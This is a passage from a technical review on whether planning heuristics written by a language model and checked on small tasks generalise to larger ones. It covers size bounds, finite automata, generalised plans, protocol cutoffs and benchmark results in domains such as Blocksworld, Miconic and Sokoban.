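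Conversely, the same paper proves that a network can be perfect on small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on all the large ones if every large graph contains at least one pattern that no small graph has. For any task of predicting a number for a whole graph that a network with *d* rounds can solve, there is such a network at most three layers deeper. One example is a network that counts edges correctly only when no node has more than a certain number of neighbours. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, but in Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, training tended to produce them when the large graphs had patterns missing from the small ones.

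The direct property requires an improving move *somewhere* in the state, and whether there is one can depend on the whole arrangement. In the circle of 15 towers, each upper block belongs on the next tower. A long row of towers can be arranged the same way, except that the last upper block belongs on a block that is already clear. In the row, the arm can lift that last upper block and place it on its target, and both actions lower the value. The circle has no last block, so it has no such move. Yet a block in the circle has the same surroundings, for several towers in each direction, as a block in the middle of the row. A program could therefore pass on every row in the training set and still get stuck on the circle, even though every neighbourhood in the circle also appears in the training tasks.

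Each of the counterexamples that Pereira and colleagues call local consists of one state and its successors, but a state describes the entire task. The stuck state in task 74 contains 36 facts, and the failure depends on all 13 possible lifts being bad.

A program can still handle cycles of every length if it looks beyond the neighbourhood. Gemini's final Blocksworld program searches its graph of misplaced blocks for cycles. Whether a cycle has two blocks or 200, the penalty applies because one block has to go somewhere else first. If a program encodes this causal structure with no limit on cycle length, there is no reason to expect it to behave differently on larger tasks.

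The trace also gives this view some support. Three of the four recorded faults appeared in tasks with at most five blocks, as one would expect if most mistakes concern the basic logic of the domain. The competition domains also contain plenty of such logic. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas give a simple strategy that works at any size for each of the ten except Sokoban.

### From Miconic to Sokoban

Bonet and Geffner (2025) found in *Learning General Policies From Examples* that the argument works better in some domains than in others. Their system learns policies, or sets of rules for choosing the next action. For example, one rule for clearing a target block is to lift a block from above the target whenever the arm is empty. The form of the rules guarantees that a policy never loops, on tasks of any size. But the system checks that the policy always has a next step and avoids dead ends only on the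 training tasks. A policy has a gap at a state where no available action fits any rule, which is the counterpart of a state without an improving successor.

For Miconic, the system learned five rules that solved all 360 training tasks and had no gaps on 31 much larger ones. For Blocksworld, it trained on five tasks with ten blocks each, and the policy had occasional gaps on tasks with 20 to 45 blocks. A short search bridged these gaps, so every task could still be solved. Two policies for versions of the sliding-tile puzzle, learned on 3×3 boards, had gaps only on some boards that were 4×4 or larger.

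A learner may miss a simple strategy even when one exists, as happened in Childsnack. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas describe one in four steps: make all the sandwiches, put them on one tray, serve the children at a table, and move on to the next table. Bonet and Geffner's learned policy solved all ten of its training tasks but only 41.7% of 120 larger ones, even with short searches to help it.

Floortile fits the locality argument only in part. A robot can paint only the tile directly above or below it, and it cannot step on a painted tile. If an unpainted tile lies between two painted ones in the same column, no robot can paint it. A program can recognise that dead end by checking three tiles. But painted tiles can also form a line across the whole grid that cuts the robots off from the tiles beyond, and a program has to check the entire line to recognise this. That line is longer in the hard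 tasks. They also have more robots that can block each other, up to 35 compared with at most three in the small tasks.

The argument is weakest for Sokoban. A program can recognise a box stuck in a corner by checking a few squares, but boxes can also block one another in groups. The training tasks have at most four boxes, so they cannot contain a dead end that requires five boxes. Bonet and Geffner's policy for single-box Sokoban on a seven-by-seven grid needed 50 rules to solve only eight training tasks, and they describe it as heavily overfitted.

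Complexity theory also gives a reason to doubt that a practical heuristic could be direct on every solvable Sokoban maze. Suppose a heuristic's values can be computed in polynomial time and are whole numbers that grow no faster than a fixed power of the maze's size. Each step of hill climbing lowers the value by at least 1, so the search stops after a polynomial number of steps. If the heuristic were direct on every solvable maze, the search would stop at a goal exactly when the maze was solvable. Hill climbing would then decide in polynomial time whether a maze is solvable, which is a PSPACE-complete problem, and few researchers believe that any polynomial-time method for such problems exists. Any such heuristic that passes the training check therefore almost certainly fails on some other maze.

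The competition's mazes may nevertheless be much easier than Sokoban in general. The largest test task has 79 boxes on a grid of 99 by 99 squares, or one box per 124 squares, compared with one per 42 in the largest training task, so there is more room to keep the boxes out of each other's way. To ensure that each task is solvable, the generator goes to the boxes one after another, pushes each some distance, and then places walls only on squares it left unused. As described, this leaves a plan that finishes moving each box before starting on the next. A heuristic could be direct on every maze of this kind and still fail on one where boxes must repeatedly be moved out of each other's way.

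## When checking finitely many small tasks is enough

For the Miconic heuristic in the previous section, tasks with two passengers and three floors already contain every case that matters. If we could calculate such a limit for any given heuristic, we could certify that heuristic with a finite check. A *size bound* for a heuristic is a number B such that if the heuristic is direct on every solvable task with at most B objects, it is direct on every solvable task in the domain. No method can calculate a size bound for every program. But for some restricted classes of programs and domains, a bound provably exists and can be quite small.

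### No method works for every program

Any Turing machine M, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, can be built into a heuristic for Blocksworld. Given a state in a task with *n* blocks, the heuristic runs M for up to *n* steps. If M halts within those steps, the heuristic returns 0. Otherwise, it returns the exact number of actions remaining, which it finds by exhaustive search. The computation always ends because M runs for at most *n* steps and the task has finitely many states.

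If M never halts, the heuristic always returns the exact number of remaining actions, so it is direct on every task. If M halts after *t* steps, the heuristic is direct on every task with fewer than *t* blocks. On all other tasks, every state has the value 0, so hill climbing gets stuck immediately unless the initial state is a goal. So the heuristic is direct on the whole domain exactly when M never halts.

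Suppose some procedure could calculate a size bound B from the code of any heuristic. To find out whether M ever halts, one would write the heuristic for M, calculate B and run M for B steps. If M had not halted by then, the heuristic would be direct on every task with at most B blocks. By the definition of a size bound, it would then be direct on all tasks, so M would never halt. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

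Every program has a size bound. If the program is faulty, the size of its smallest failing task works, and if it is direct everywhere, any number works. But no general method can calculate the bound.

Allowing only fast programs does not help, because the same construction works in Miconic with the simple heuristic from the previous section in place of exhaustive search. That heuristic is direct on every task and quick to compute, and running M for *n* steps is also quick.

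The failure may first appear on large tasks. If you start with 27 and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you reach 1 after 111 steps. A Blocksworld heuristic that runs this calculation in place of M is direct on every task with up to 110 blocks, which includes all the easy competition tasks, but useless on all the hard ones. Another version could check whether every even number from 4 to *n* is the sum of two primes, and return 0 everywhere if it finds an exception. Certifying that heuristic would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

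A size bound for all Python programs would have to cover such programs too, even though a language model is unlikely to write one when asked for a Blocksworld heuristic. A usable bound therefore has to be limited to a narrower class of programs.

### Two small machines that differ do so early

A *finite automaton* is a much weaker kind of program. It reads an input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, which are its only memory. When the input ends, the automaton's state determines whether it accepts or rejects the input.

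Consider two automata with three states each. Automaton A accepts an input if its length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. It cycles through the states A0, A1 and A2 and accepts in A2. Automaton B accepts nonempty inputs of even length. It goes from B0 to B1 to B2, then alternates between B1 and B2, accepting in B2. Both reject inputs of length 0, 1 and 3 and accept those of length 2. They first differ at length 4, which B accepts and A rejects.

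If two automata with at most *c* states differ at all, they differ on some input of length at most 2*c* − 2. For example, two automata with at most three states that agree on every input of up to four symbols agree on all inputs. The proof starts by listing the states of both automata together and sorting them into groups. Two states are in the same group at length *k* if every input of up to *k* symbols gives the same answer from either state.

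| Inputs of length up to | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A0, A1, B0, B1}, {A2, B2} | 2 |
| 1 | {A0, B0}, {A1, B1}, {A2, B2} | 3 |
| 2 | {A0, B0}, {A1, B1}, {A2}, {B2} | 4 |
| 3 | {A0, B0}, {A1}, {B1}, {A2}, {B2} | 5 |
| 4 | {A0}, {B0}, {A1}, {B1}, {A2}, {B2} | 6 |

Two states stay together in the next row exactly when they are together now and every symbol takes them to states that are together now. Each row therefore determines the next, so if one row repeats the row before it, all later rows are the same. Until then, every row has at least one more group than the last. The first row has at least two groups, since otherwise all states would give the same answer and the machines could not differ. There are only 2*c* states, so no row can have more than 2*c* groups. The grouping therefore stops changing after at most 2*c* − 2 steps. If the two start states are still together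 at that point, they stay together for inputs of any length.

The guarantee requires checking *every* input up to the bound. With a two-symbol alphabet, there are 31 inputs of length 4 or less. For automata with ten states, the bound is length 18, which means 524,287 inputs. A training set of 99 tasks, by contrast, leaves out most of the small tasks in a domain like Blocksworld.

### What the bound means for learning

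Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training inputs must be for a learner to get all longer inputs right. Their learner sees the correct answer for every input up to some length and chooses the simplest hypothesis that fits. They prove that for an automaton with *c* states, inputs of length up to 2*c* − 2 are enough. The learner never chooses an automaton with more than *c* states, because the correct one fits. Any wrong automaton with at most *c* states gives a wrong answer on some input the learner has seen, so the learner doesn't choose that either.

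They also show that a class of hypotheses has a computable bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two hypotheses in the class always give the same answers. No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars, the systems of rewriting rules that describe, for example, the syntax of programming languages. If there were a computable bound, one could decide whether two grammars are equivalent by comparing them on all inputs up to that length. The argument has the same form as the one about heuristics and Turing machines. Here too, a sufficient length exists for each grammar, and the learner eventually settles on a correct answer, but nobody can calculate that length in advance.

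Chen, Ma and Li obtain bounds for two simple classes of programs in C-RASP, a small language of counting operations that researchers use to study what transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can compute. A program in the simpler class accepts a string of zeros and ones if *a* times the number of ones exceeds *b* times the length plus *d*. If *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers between −T and T, a training length that grows with the square of T is enough. Larger numbers allow finer distinctions, which may show only in longer strings. For example, the rules "more than half are ones" and "more than five ninths are ones" agree on all strings with fewer than nine symbols.

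Programs in the other class compare the share of ones with K thresholds at every point in the string, then weigh how often the share exceeded each one. For these programs, the sufficient length grows like T raised to a power proportional to K, so even short programs can have a bound far too large for any practical check.

These theorems assume a learner that always finds the simplest hypothesis, which is computationally intractable in general, and they don't cover ordinary neural network training. They also don't carry over directly to planning. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that a variant of C-RASP can express a test of plan validity if no action in the domain ever makes a fact false, and that it cannot do so for some ordinary domains. Both results assume a fixed set of objects, so they concern longer plans rather than larger tasks.

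### Planning with a single counter

Research on *generalised plans* is closer to the problem of larger tasks. A generalised plan is a program that takes any task in a domain and returns a plan for it. Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, proposed searching for a looping plan separately from proving it correct. According to *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022), his planner tested its plans only up to a chosen value of one numeric quantity. That quantity might be the number of strokes needed to fell a tree. Hu and Levesque (2010), in *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, then identified a class of problems for which passing a finite test of this kind proves the plan correct.

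Hu and De Giacomo (2011), in *Generalized Planning*, give a simplified version of the class. A state consists of the number of objects still to be processed and *m* yes-or-no properties. Five conditions apply:

- The number can take any value at the start, but the properties always start the same way.
- Each action lowers the number by one or leaves it alone.
- As long as the number is above zero, the effect of an action does not depend on it.
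- The plan can observe whether the number is zero, but not how large it is.
- A goal can be reached only when the number is zero.

For example, a robot might have to wash a pile of plates. The number is how many plates are unwashed, and the only property is whether the robot is holding one. A simple plan has two internal states. In the starting state, the robot stops if no unwashed plates remain. Otherwise, it picks one up and the plan switches to the second state. In the second state, the robot washes the plate and the plan switches back.

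By the theorem, if a plan with *l* internal states solves the task for every number of objects from 0 to *l* × 2*ᵐ* + 1, it solves the task for any number of objects. For the plates, this upper limit is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so passing six tests, with 0 to 5 plates, proves that the plan can wash any number of plates.

The proof idea resembles the one for automata. After each plate, the plan's internal state and whether the robot is holding anything form one of four possible combinations. While plates remain, neither the plan nor the world depends on how many, so each combination determines the next, and the sequence can go through at most four different combinations before it repeats. In a run that starts with 1,000 plates, the combination after the last plate must therefore have already occurred after one of the first four plates. A task with only that many plates finishes its washing in the same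 combination, and the two runs are identical from there. If the small run reaches the goal, so does the large one.

A plan that washes 99 plates properly and drops the hundredth has to count that far, which takes at least 50 internal states with one property. The theorem then requires tests with up to at least 101 plates, which would reveal the fault. No such test works for the heuristic built from a Turing machine, because it can count arbitrarily far with a program of fixed length.

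Hu and De Giacomo also prove a result that does not involve the size of the plan. If a plan solves all tasks with up to 2*ᵐ* objects, then some plan, though not necessarily the same one, solves all tasks in the family. For example, a plan without loops might solve the tasks with zero, one and two plates but have no instructions for a third. They construct the general plan by finding two points in the largest run at which the properties are the same, and looping the plan back from the later point to the earlier one.

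The finite test depends on having a single number that only falls. A program with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero can imitate any Turing machine, a standard result in computability theory, so the undecidability argument applies again to plans of that kind. Blocksworld is outside the one-dimensional class for a simpler reason: it matters which block is on which, so the arm can't deal with the blocks independently.

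### Goals that need only a few actions each

Finite guarantees are also possible when objects interact, if the interactions are short. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) presents Moose, a planner that learns rules from small tasks. Moose takes the goals of a training task one at a time and finds a shortest plan for each. It then uses *goal regression*, which means working backwards through the plan to determine which facts each remaining part of it needs.

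In their example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to bring in a cake from the backyard. The shortest plan has four actions: go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go to the kitchen, put down the cake. The last action requires the robot to be in the kitchen holding the cake. The last two actions together require it to be in the backyard holding the cake. The complete plan requires the robot to be in the kitchen with a free hand and the cake to be in the backyard. These conditions leave out the dog because no action needs it. Moose then replaces the cake and the two places with variables, so the four resulting rules work for any item and any pair of places, however many other objects the task contains.

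The guarantee for such rules rests on two conditions:

1. Achieving the goals one after another must always work, in any order and with any shortest plan for each goal.
2. Some fixed number C must limit the length of all these shortest plans, across all tasks.

Under these conditions, a finite set of rules solves every task in the class, and some finite training set is enough for Moose to learn them. The second condition keeps the set of rules finite. If each action involves at most two objects, as in the example, a plan with at most C actions involves at most 2C objects. Once variables replace the objects, only finitely many combinations of facts and actions remain. Every large task then breaks up into pieces that have already occurred in small ones.

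Both conditions exclude familiar domains. Blocksworld violates the first, as an example known as the Sussman anomaly shows. Suppose b3 is on b1 and b2 is on the table, and the goal is to have b1 on b2 and b2 on b3. If the arm first puts b2 on b3, it has to take both blocks off again to reach b1. If it first clears b1 and puts b1 on b2, it has to remove b1 again before it can lift b2.

The second condition fails when a truck can drive only between neighbouring towns, because the shortest plan for a delivery then gets longer as the map grows, and no C is large enough for all maps. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues removed path-finding from Rovers and Transport in their experiments with this type of planner.

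They also tested how often the goal-by-goal method works in 38 domains from planning competitions between 1998 and 2023. For each task they put the goals in a random order and ran an optimal planner on each goal in turn. This produced an output for 1,184 tasks, and 590 of the outputs were valid plans. In 13 domains every output was valid, which is consistent with the first condition but does not establish it, because they tried only one order per task. They did not test whether any C exists.

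Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a sufficient training set exists, not that a particular set is large enough. The proof allows the sufficient set to be exponentially large in the size of the domain description. A user who wants the guarantee has to make sure that the training set includes all the necessary cases, because a sample could miss some.

### Any number of identical processes

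Engineers face the same question when they verify network or processor protocols, which have to work with any number of processes. The number of processes corresponds to the number of objects in a planning task. A number of processes is called a *cutoff* if a property that holds for systems of that size also holds for systems of every other size.

Suppose all processes run the same program with *k* local states and start in the same state. One process moves at a time, and each move is either always allowed or allowed only when at least one other process is in a particular state. By a simple theorem, *k* is then a cutoff for the property "no process ever reaches the failure state".

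To prove this, suppose a system with a million processes can fail. We can list the local states in the order in which processes first enter them, up to the failure state. This list has at most *k* entries. The first process to enter a state came from a state earlier in the list, and any state it needed another process to be in is also earlier in the list. A small system can therefore reproduce the failure by leaving one process in the initial state, then moving a new process to each later state in turn and leaving it there. The stopped processes already meet every condition the next one needs. This takes at most *k* processes, and any others can remain idle.

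For example, each process might go through stages 0, 1, 2 and 3, where stage 3 is the failure. A process can advance only if another process is at the same stage. Each advance therefore leaves at least one process behind, so reaching stage 3 takes at least four processes. The failure appears in the test with four processes but not in tests with one, two or three. The theorem guarantees that a program with four local states is safe at every size if it passes the test with four processes.

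The proof works because adding processes never prevents a move. If a process could also require that *no* other process is in a certain state, processes that have stopped could block it. The proof also relies on the processes having no fixed arrangement. If they were arranged in a row and each could read its neighbours' states, they could serve as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. A row of *n* processes could then fail exactly when the machine halts using at most *n* cells, so no method could calculate a cutoff for every such system.

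### What supplies the bound

In all the positive cases, something limits how much information about a task's size can affect the outcome. An automaton has *c* states, a one-dimensional plan has *l* states and *m* properties, a goal takes at most C actions, and a process has *k* local states. The row of processes shows that a small program is not enough unless the domain is also limited in some way. De Giacomo et al. (2016) prove a related result that limits the domain's facts. If each type of fact never holds for more than a fixed number of object combinations at once, an algorithm can verify properties even with infinitely many objects. Blocksworld fails this condition too, because any number of blocks can be on the table.

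A heuristic can have a size bound in the same way. Take the Miconic heuristic from the previous section, but allow any three weights in place of its 4 for each waiting passenger, 2 for each passenger in the lift and −1 when somebody can board or leave. Assume that each passenger boards and leaves only once. Whether a state has an improving successor then depends on the three weights and on the answers to five questions:

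- Can anyone board here?
- Can anyone leave here?
- Do at least two passengers need this floor?
- Does anyone need another floor?
- Is there another floor that nobody needs?

Every combination of answers that occurs in a large task also occurs in some reachable state with at most three passengers and three floors. So if every non-goal state in these small tasks has an improving successor, then so does every non-goal state in every Miconic task. Since the domain has no dead ends, the heuristic is then direct on all Miconic tasks. There are only 802 of these small tasks with at least one passenger, even counting those that differ only in names, and none has more than 81 states. Checking all of them would certify any choice of weights that passes.

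The same restriction can also exclude every good heuristic. An example is the class of Blocksworld heuristics that add one weight for each misplaced block and another if the arm holds a block. The small swap task alone rules out this whole class, because either lifting a block does not lower the value, or putting it down raises the value again, as it did when the deadlock penalty was simply deleted.

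Gemini's final Blocksworld program avoids this by searching for cycles among the misplaced blocks. It can do so because Python allows loops and data structures of any size, and Python sets no limit on how such a program may depend on the number of objects. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* that, for the Python plans language models wrote in earlier research, too, only manual analysis could show that they solved every task. Using a size bound would require restricting the language in which the model writes, or proving that a particular program depends on the task only in some limited way. Pereira and colleagues' training check does neither, so no number of small tasks is known to be enough for the programs it accepts.

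## How checked heuristics fared on larger tasks

Without a size bound, the programs have to be run on larger tasks to find out how they perform there. Pereira and colleagues used each of the 30 programs from their repair loop, three per domain, to guide hill climbing on the 90 test tasks in the program's domain, with a limit of five minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They no longer used Gemini 3.1 Pro at this stage.

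### Solved, stuck or out of time

The three runs solved an average of 623.3 of the 900 test tasks (standard deviation 6.7), for a total of 1,870 solved tasks in 2,700 evaluations. Hill climbing got stuck only once, on a Floortile task. According to Pereira and colleagues, every other evaluation either found a plan or reached the time limit, which leaves 829 timeouts.

| Outcome | Evaluations | Share |
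|---|---|---|
| reached a goal | 1,870 | 69.3% |
| got stuck | 1 | 0.04% |
| ran out of time | 829 | 30.7% |

The stuck state in Floortile is a counterexample, so one of the 30 programs is not direct on its whole domain, although it had passed the training check. The test found no counterexample for the other 29.

### What a timeout leaves open

A run that times out has not reached a goal, so it does not show that hill climbing works on that task. It also does not refute the property, because it has not reached a state without an improving successor. Running past the five-minute limit could lead to either outcome.

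The success rate of hill climbing therefore depends on how one counts the 829 timeouts. It is 69.3% if they all count as failures, but excluding them leaves 1,870 successes in 1,871 evaluations. Larger tasks generally take longer, so excluding the timeouts probably removes many of the tasks that matter most here.

Some timeouts may have nothing to do with the heuristic. Before searching, the planner has to *ground* the task by listing the facts and actions that the task's objects make possible. According to the website of the competition's learning track, IPC (2023), some tasks may be hard to ground. The largest Blocksworld test task has 488 blocks, so there are about 476,000 ways to pick up, put down, stack or unstack one. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) gives a maximum of 294,553 facts for a Rovers task. If time ran out during grounding,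 the planner never called the heuristic, so the run did not test it. Pereira and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Other timeouts do depend on the heuristic. In Blocksworld, the three programs solved 77.3 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5. The only results that fit these figures are 84, 84 and 64 tasks, or 89, 77 and 66, so the weakest program solved at least 20 fewer tasks than the best. All three had passed the same training check and none got stuck on a test task, so the difference must come from running time. One program may take longer to compute its values or may lead hill climbing along longer paths.

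The planner's speed also matters. Pereira and colleagues used Pyperplan, a planner written in Python for teaching. Corrêa and colleagues had earlier compared it with Fast Downward, an optimised planner written in C++, on eight of the ten domains. Both planners ran greedy best-first search with *FF*, a standard general-purpose heuristic that plans as if actions never made a fact false and uses the length of that plan to estimate the distance to the goal. With half an hour per task, Pyperplan solved 243 of 720 tasks and Fast Downward solved 295. A faster planner would probably turn some of the 829 timeouts into plans or counterexamples.

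Giving the same planner more time may help less. In Pereira and colleagues' test, FF solved 218 of those 720 tasks with five minutes per task, and only 25 more with thirty. Hill climbing might benefit more, because it doesn't spend time on alternatives that lead nowhere.

### One path through each task

Pereira and colleagues conclude that their heuristics are "effectively direct" on the test tasks. The experiment supports a narrower claim, even for the tasks that hill climbing solved, because hill climbing makes only one choice at each step and directness covers all of them. In the Blocksworld task with 14 towers, described in the section on the training check, a complete check examines 131,072 states, of which hill climbing visits 29.

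A heuristic that is not direct can still let hill climbing solve every task in a domain. One such heuristic for Spanner adds up the distance to the gate, the number of loose nuts, and twice the number of spanners not yet picked up. Picking up a spanner lowers the value by 2, while walking one step towards the gate or tightening a nut lowers it by 1. If hill climbing always moves to the successor with the lowest value, the man picks up every spanner at each location before he walks on, so he arrives at the gate with all of them and tightens every nut.

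But walking past a spanner also lowers the value. A man who walks past every spanner reaches the gate without one and gets stuck. The heuristic is therefore not direct on any task that has a loose nut and has all its spanners along the corridor. Hill climbing with the lowest-value rule would still solve every solvable task of this kind given enough time, and a test like the one on the 900 tasks would record no violation.

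The training check would reject this heuristic on the first such task, because the check also follows the path on which the man leaves the spanners behind. The check on small tasks and the runs on large tasks therefore give stronger evidence together than separately. A heuristic that passed a completed check on the small tasks can have this kind of fault only on tasks outside the training set. The runs on larger tasks would then reveal the fault if hill climbing happened to follow a faulty path.

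Pereira and colleagues' result applies to the choices their hill climbing made. A search that picks improving successors at random, or by lower action cost, will visit states that neither the training check nor the test runs examined.

### How many of the tasks were larger

Pereira and colleagues' test set in *LeanPlan* is out-of-distribution as a whole, meaning that its distribution of tasks differs from that of the training set, but a third of its tasks are easy, like the training tasks. By their count, 305 of the 900 have no more objects than the largest training task in their domain. Even if every run solved all 305, the runs must also have solved an average of about 318 of the 595 larger tasks, or 53%. The true average could be higher, because some of the unsolved tasks may have been among the 305.

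The same reasoning works for each domain separately, since each has 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard tasks. If a program solved 75 of a domain's 90 tasks, at least 45 of those were medium or hard, and at least 15 were hard. In the table, "growth" compares the upper end of the hard range with the upper end of the easy range, using the size measure that Pereira and colleagues chose for each domain, such as blocks or passengers. For Floortile, it compares the number of tiles in the whole grid.

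| Domain | Growth | Solved per run | Timeouts in three runs | Medium or hard solved, at least | Hard solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 17 times | 77.3 | 38 | 47.3 | 17.3 |
| Childsnack | 30 times | 71.7 | 55 | 41.7 | 11.7 |
| Ferry | 50 times | 72.3 | 53 | 42.3 | 12.3 |
| Floortile | 21 times | 40.7 | 147 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Miconic | 50 times | 90.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Rovers | 7.5 times | 42.7 | 142 | 12.7 | 0 |
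| Satellite | 10 times | 55.7 | 103 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 20 times | 30.0 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanner | 50 times | 75.0 | 45 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Transport | 8 times | 68.0 | 66 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | | 623.3 | 829 | 323.3 | 94.3 |

The evidence is strongest in Miconic, where all three programs solved all 90 tasks, including those with hundreds of passengers. In five other domains, runs solved at least eight hard tasks on average. In the remaining four, the totals alone do not show that hill climbing solved any hard tasks.

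Pereira and colleagues find the Sokoban result especially striking because the domain is PSPACE-complete and none of the 270 evaluations ended in a stuck state. However, 180 of them timed out. Each program solved exactly 30 tasks, which is also the number of easy tasks, so the solved tasks were probably the easy ones. If so, every solved maze had at most four boxes, like the training mazes, and the test produced no evidence that the heuristics work on larger ones. Brute force can also solve mazes of that size. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues solved 27 of the 90 Sokoban tasks with an unguided search.

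A program that solved the maze internally and returned the exact number of remaining actions would produce this result, because it would work on small mazes and reach the five-minute limit on large ones without getting stuck. Pereira and colleagues do not describe their Sokoban programs, so this is only a possibility, but it shows why the absence of stuck states means little when two thirds of the evaluations time out.

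The training check did not use the test tasks, but Gemini may have seen them, and strategies for solving them, in its own training. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas published the tasks and code online in 2023, and their slides include a strategy for nearly every domain. Pereira and colleagues refer to earlier studies that analyzed this problem using disguised tasks and unfamiliar domains. Their own experiment shows how programs transfer from small tasks to large ones in well-known domains, but not whether the model would write equally good programs for a domain it had never seen.

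### Heuristics without the check

To find out what the training check contributes, Pereira and colleagues compared their programs with three alternatives:

- *Sample-and-select*, the earlier method of keeping the best of 25 programs, which they repeated with Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- *Coverage feedback*, a version of the repair loop without the property. When a program fails to solve a training task in time, the model learns which task it was and how many states the search expanded, and it has to write a program that solves more tasks.
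- *FF*, the general-purpose heuristic described above.

They tested all three with greedy best-first search and hill climbing, but reported results for their own programs only with hill climbing. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 90. The figures for the checked programs and coverage feedback are averages over three runs.

| Domain | Checked, hill climbing | Sample-and-select, best-first | Sample-and-select, hill climbing | Coverage feedback, best-first | Coverage feedback, hill climbing | FF, best-first | FF, hill climbing |
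|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 77.3 | 84 | 90 | 81.0 | 49.7 | 23 | 0 |
| Childsnack | 71.7 | 58 | 70 | 58.0 | 46.7 | 12 | 0 |
| Ferry | 72.3 | 67 | 71 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 45 | 0 |
| Floortile | 40.7 | 30 | 0 | 39.0 | 15.7 | 11 | 0 |
| Miconic | 90.0 | 83 | 7 | 82.0 | 34.0 | 61 | 1 |
| Rovers | 42.7 | 44 | 12 | 36.7 | 20.7 | 29 | 2 |
| Satellite | 55.7 | 57 | 60 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 35 | 17 |
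| Sokoban | 30.0 | 30 | 0 | 26.7 | 12.7 | 29 | 1 |
| Spanner | 75.0 | 66 | 79 | 66.0 | 79.0 | 30 | 6 |
| Transport | 68.0 | 54 | 41 | 62.7 | 47.3 | 23 | 3 |
| Total | 623.3 | 573 | 430 | 572.7 | 412.3 | 298 | 30 |

The checked programs solved the most tasks in total. With hill climbing, they solved about 193 more than sample-and-select, but this advantage came from only half of the domains. The checked programs solved 27 to 83 more tasks in each of Floortile, Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. In Childsnack and Ferry, the two methods differed by less than two tasks. In Blocksworld, Satellite and Spanner, the unchecked programs did better.

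The clearest of these results is in Blocksworld, where a program that nobody had tested for the property solved all 90 tasks by hill climbing, while the checked programs averaged 77.3. The checked programs ran out of time on the Blocksworld tasks they failed, since the only evaluation in which a checked program got stuck was in Floortile. This may be partly due to how the two methods choose a program. Corrêa and colleagues describe how sample-and-select breaks ties between equally successful programs with a score based on running time. The repair loop accepts the first program that passes, however slow it is.

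That explanation works less well for Spanner, where the programs from coverage feedback also solved 79 tasks in every run, compared with 75 for every checked program. Two of the three checked programs were first attempts, so repair can't explain why those two solved four fewer tasks.

Several unchecked programs were evidently already close to direct. In Blocksworld, Childsnack, Ferry, Satellite and Spanner, sample-and-select solved more tasks with hill climbing than with best-first search, so getting stuck cannot have been a serious problem there. This fits the training results, in which seven of the 30 repair-loop runs needed no repair.

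The comparison between 623.3 and 573 is also harder to interpret because the two figures differ in the search as well as in the heuristics. When a heuristic is direct, each state that best-first search expands has a successor with a lower value than anything on its list of alternatives. The search therefore goes straight to a goal, just as hill climbing does, without using the list. Maintaining the list still takes time and memory, so some of the lead of 50 tasks may come from hill climbing not having to do so.

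Using the better of the two searches in each domain raises sample-and-select's total to 611, only about 12 below that of the checked programs. That choice depends on the test results, which would not be available in advance. But a planner could do something similar by starting with hill climbing and switching to best-first search when hill climbing gets stuck.

Sample-and-select's figures are also less certain than they look. Pereira and colleagues report no standard deviations because the search is deterministic once the program is fixed, but another 25 samples could lead to a different choice of program. In Miconic, for example, the selected program solved 83 tasks with best-first search and only 7 with hill climbing, and nothing in the selection process would have favoured a program suited to hill climbing.

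Part of the progress since the earlier work comes from the language model. On the eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues tested, sample-and-select solved 373 tasks with programs by DeepSeek R1 and half an hour per task. With programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 449, a gain of 76, in only five minutes per task. The checked programs solved 495 on the same domains, so the repair loop with hill climbing added another 46.

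### What the property adds

Coverage feedback is the *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. It keeps the repeated repairs but replaces the direct-property test with a report on solved tasks. With best-first search, its programs solved 572.7 tasks on average, almost exactly as many as sample-and-select. With hill climbing, they solved 412.3, about 211 fewer than the checked programs. Repeated repair without the property test therefore did not produce heuristics that worked reliably with hill climbing.

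Results with coverage feedback also varied much more from run to run. With hill climbing, the total had a standard deviation of 41.9, compared with 6.7 for the checked programs. In Miconic, the published average of 34.0 and standard deviation of 48.59 are possible only if one program solved all 90 tasks, another solved 9 and the third solved 3. Gemini therefore wrote a Miconic heuristic that worked perfectly with hill climbing in only one of the three runs when it wasn't told about the property. With the training check in the loop, all three programs solved all 90 tasks.

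The check had a similar effect in Sokoban and Floortile. With hill climbing, the programs chosen by sample-and-select solved no tasks in either domain, while the checked programs solved 30 in Sokoban and 40.7 in Floortile. Even if all the Sokoban tasks were easy, they were not in the training set, so the repairs carried over to unseen mazes of the same size.

Pereira and colleagues also compared how many states the searches expanded on tasks that both methods solved. The checked programs needed fewer expansions than programs from coverage feedback, and sometimes several orders of magnitude fewer than sample-and-select with best-first search. Leaving out tasks that only one method solved tends to favour the method that solves fewer tasks.

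The ablation removes the definition of the direct property, the counterexample and the rule that rejects a program with a stuck state. It also requires success with best-first search, which can often recover from the states where hill climbing stops. Because these changes are made at once, the experiment shows that the combination works but cannot separate the value of the counterexample from that of the definition or the rejection rule. Two more versions of the loop would help, one that explains the property without giving a counterexample and one that reports coverage under hill climbing, but Pereira and colleagues did not test them.

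## How other learned planners fare as tasks grow

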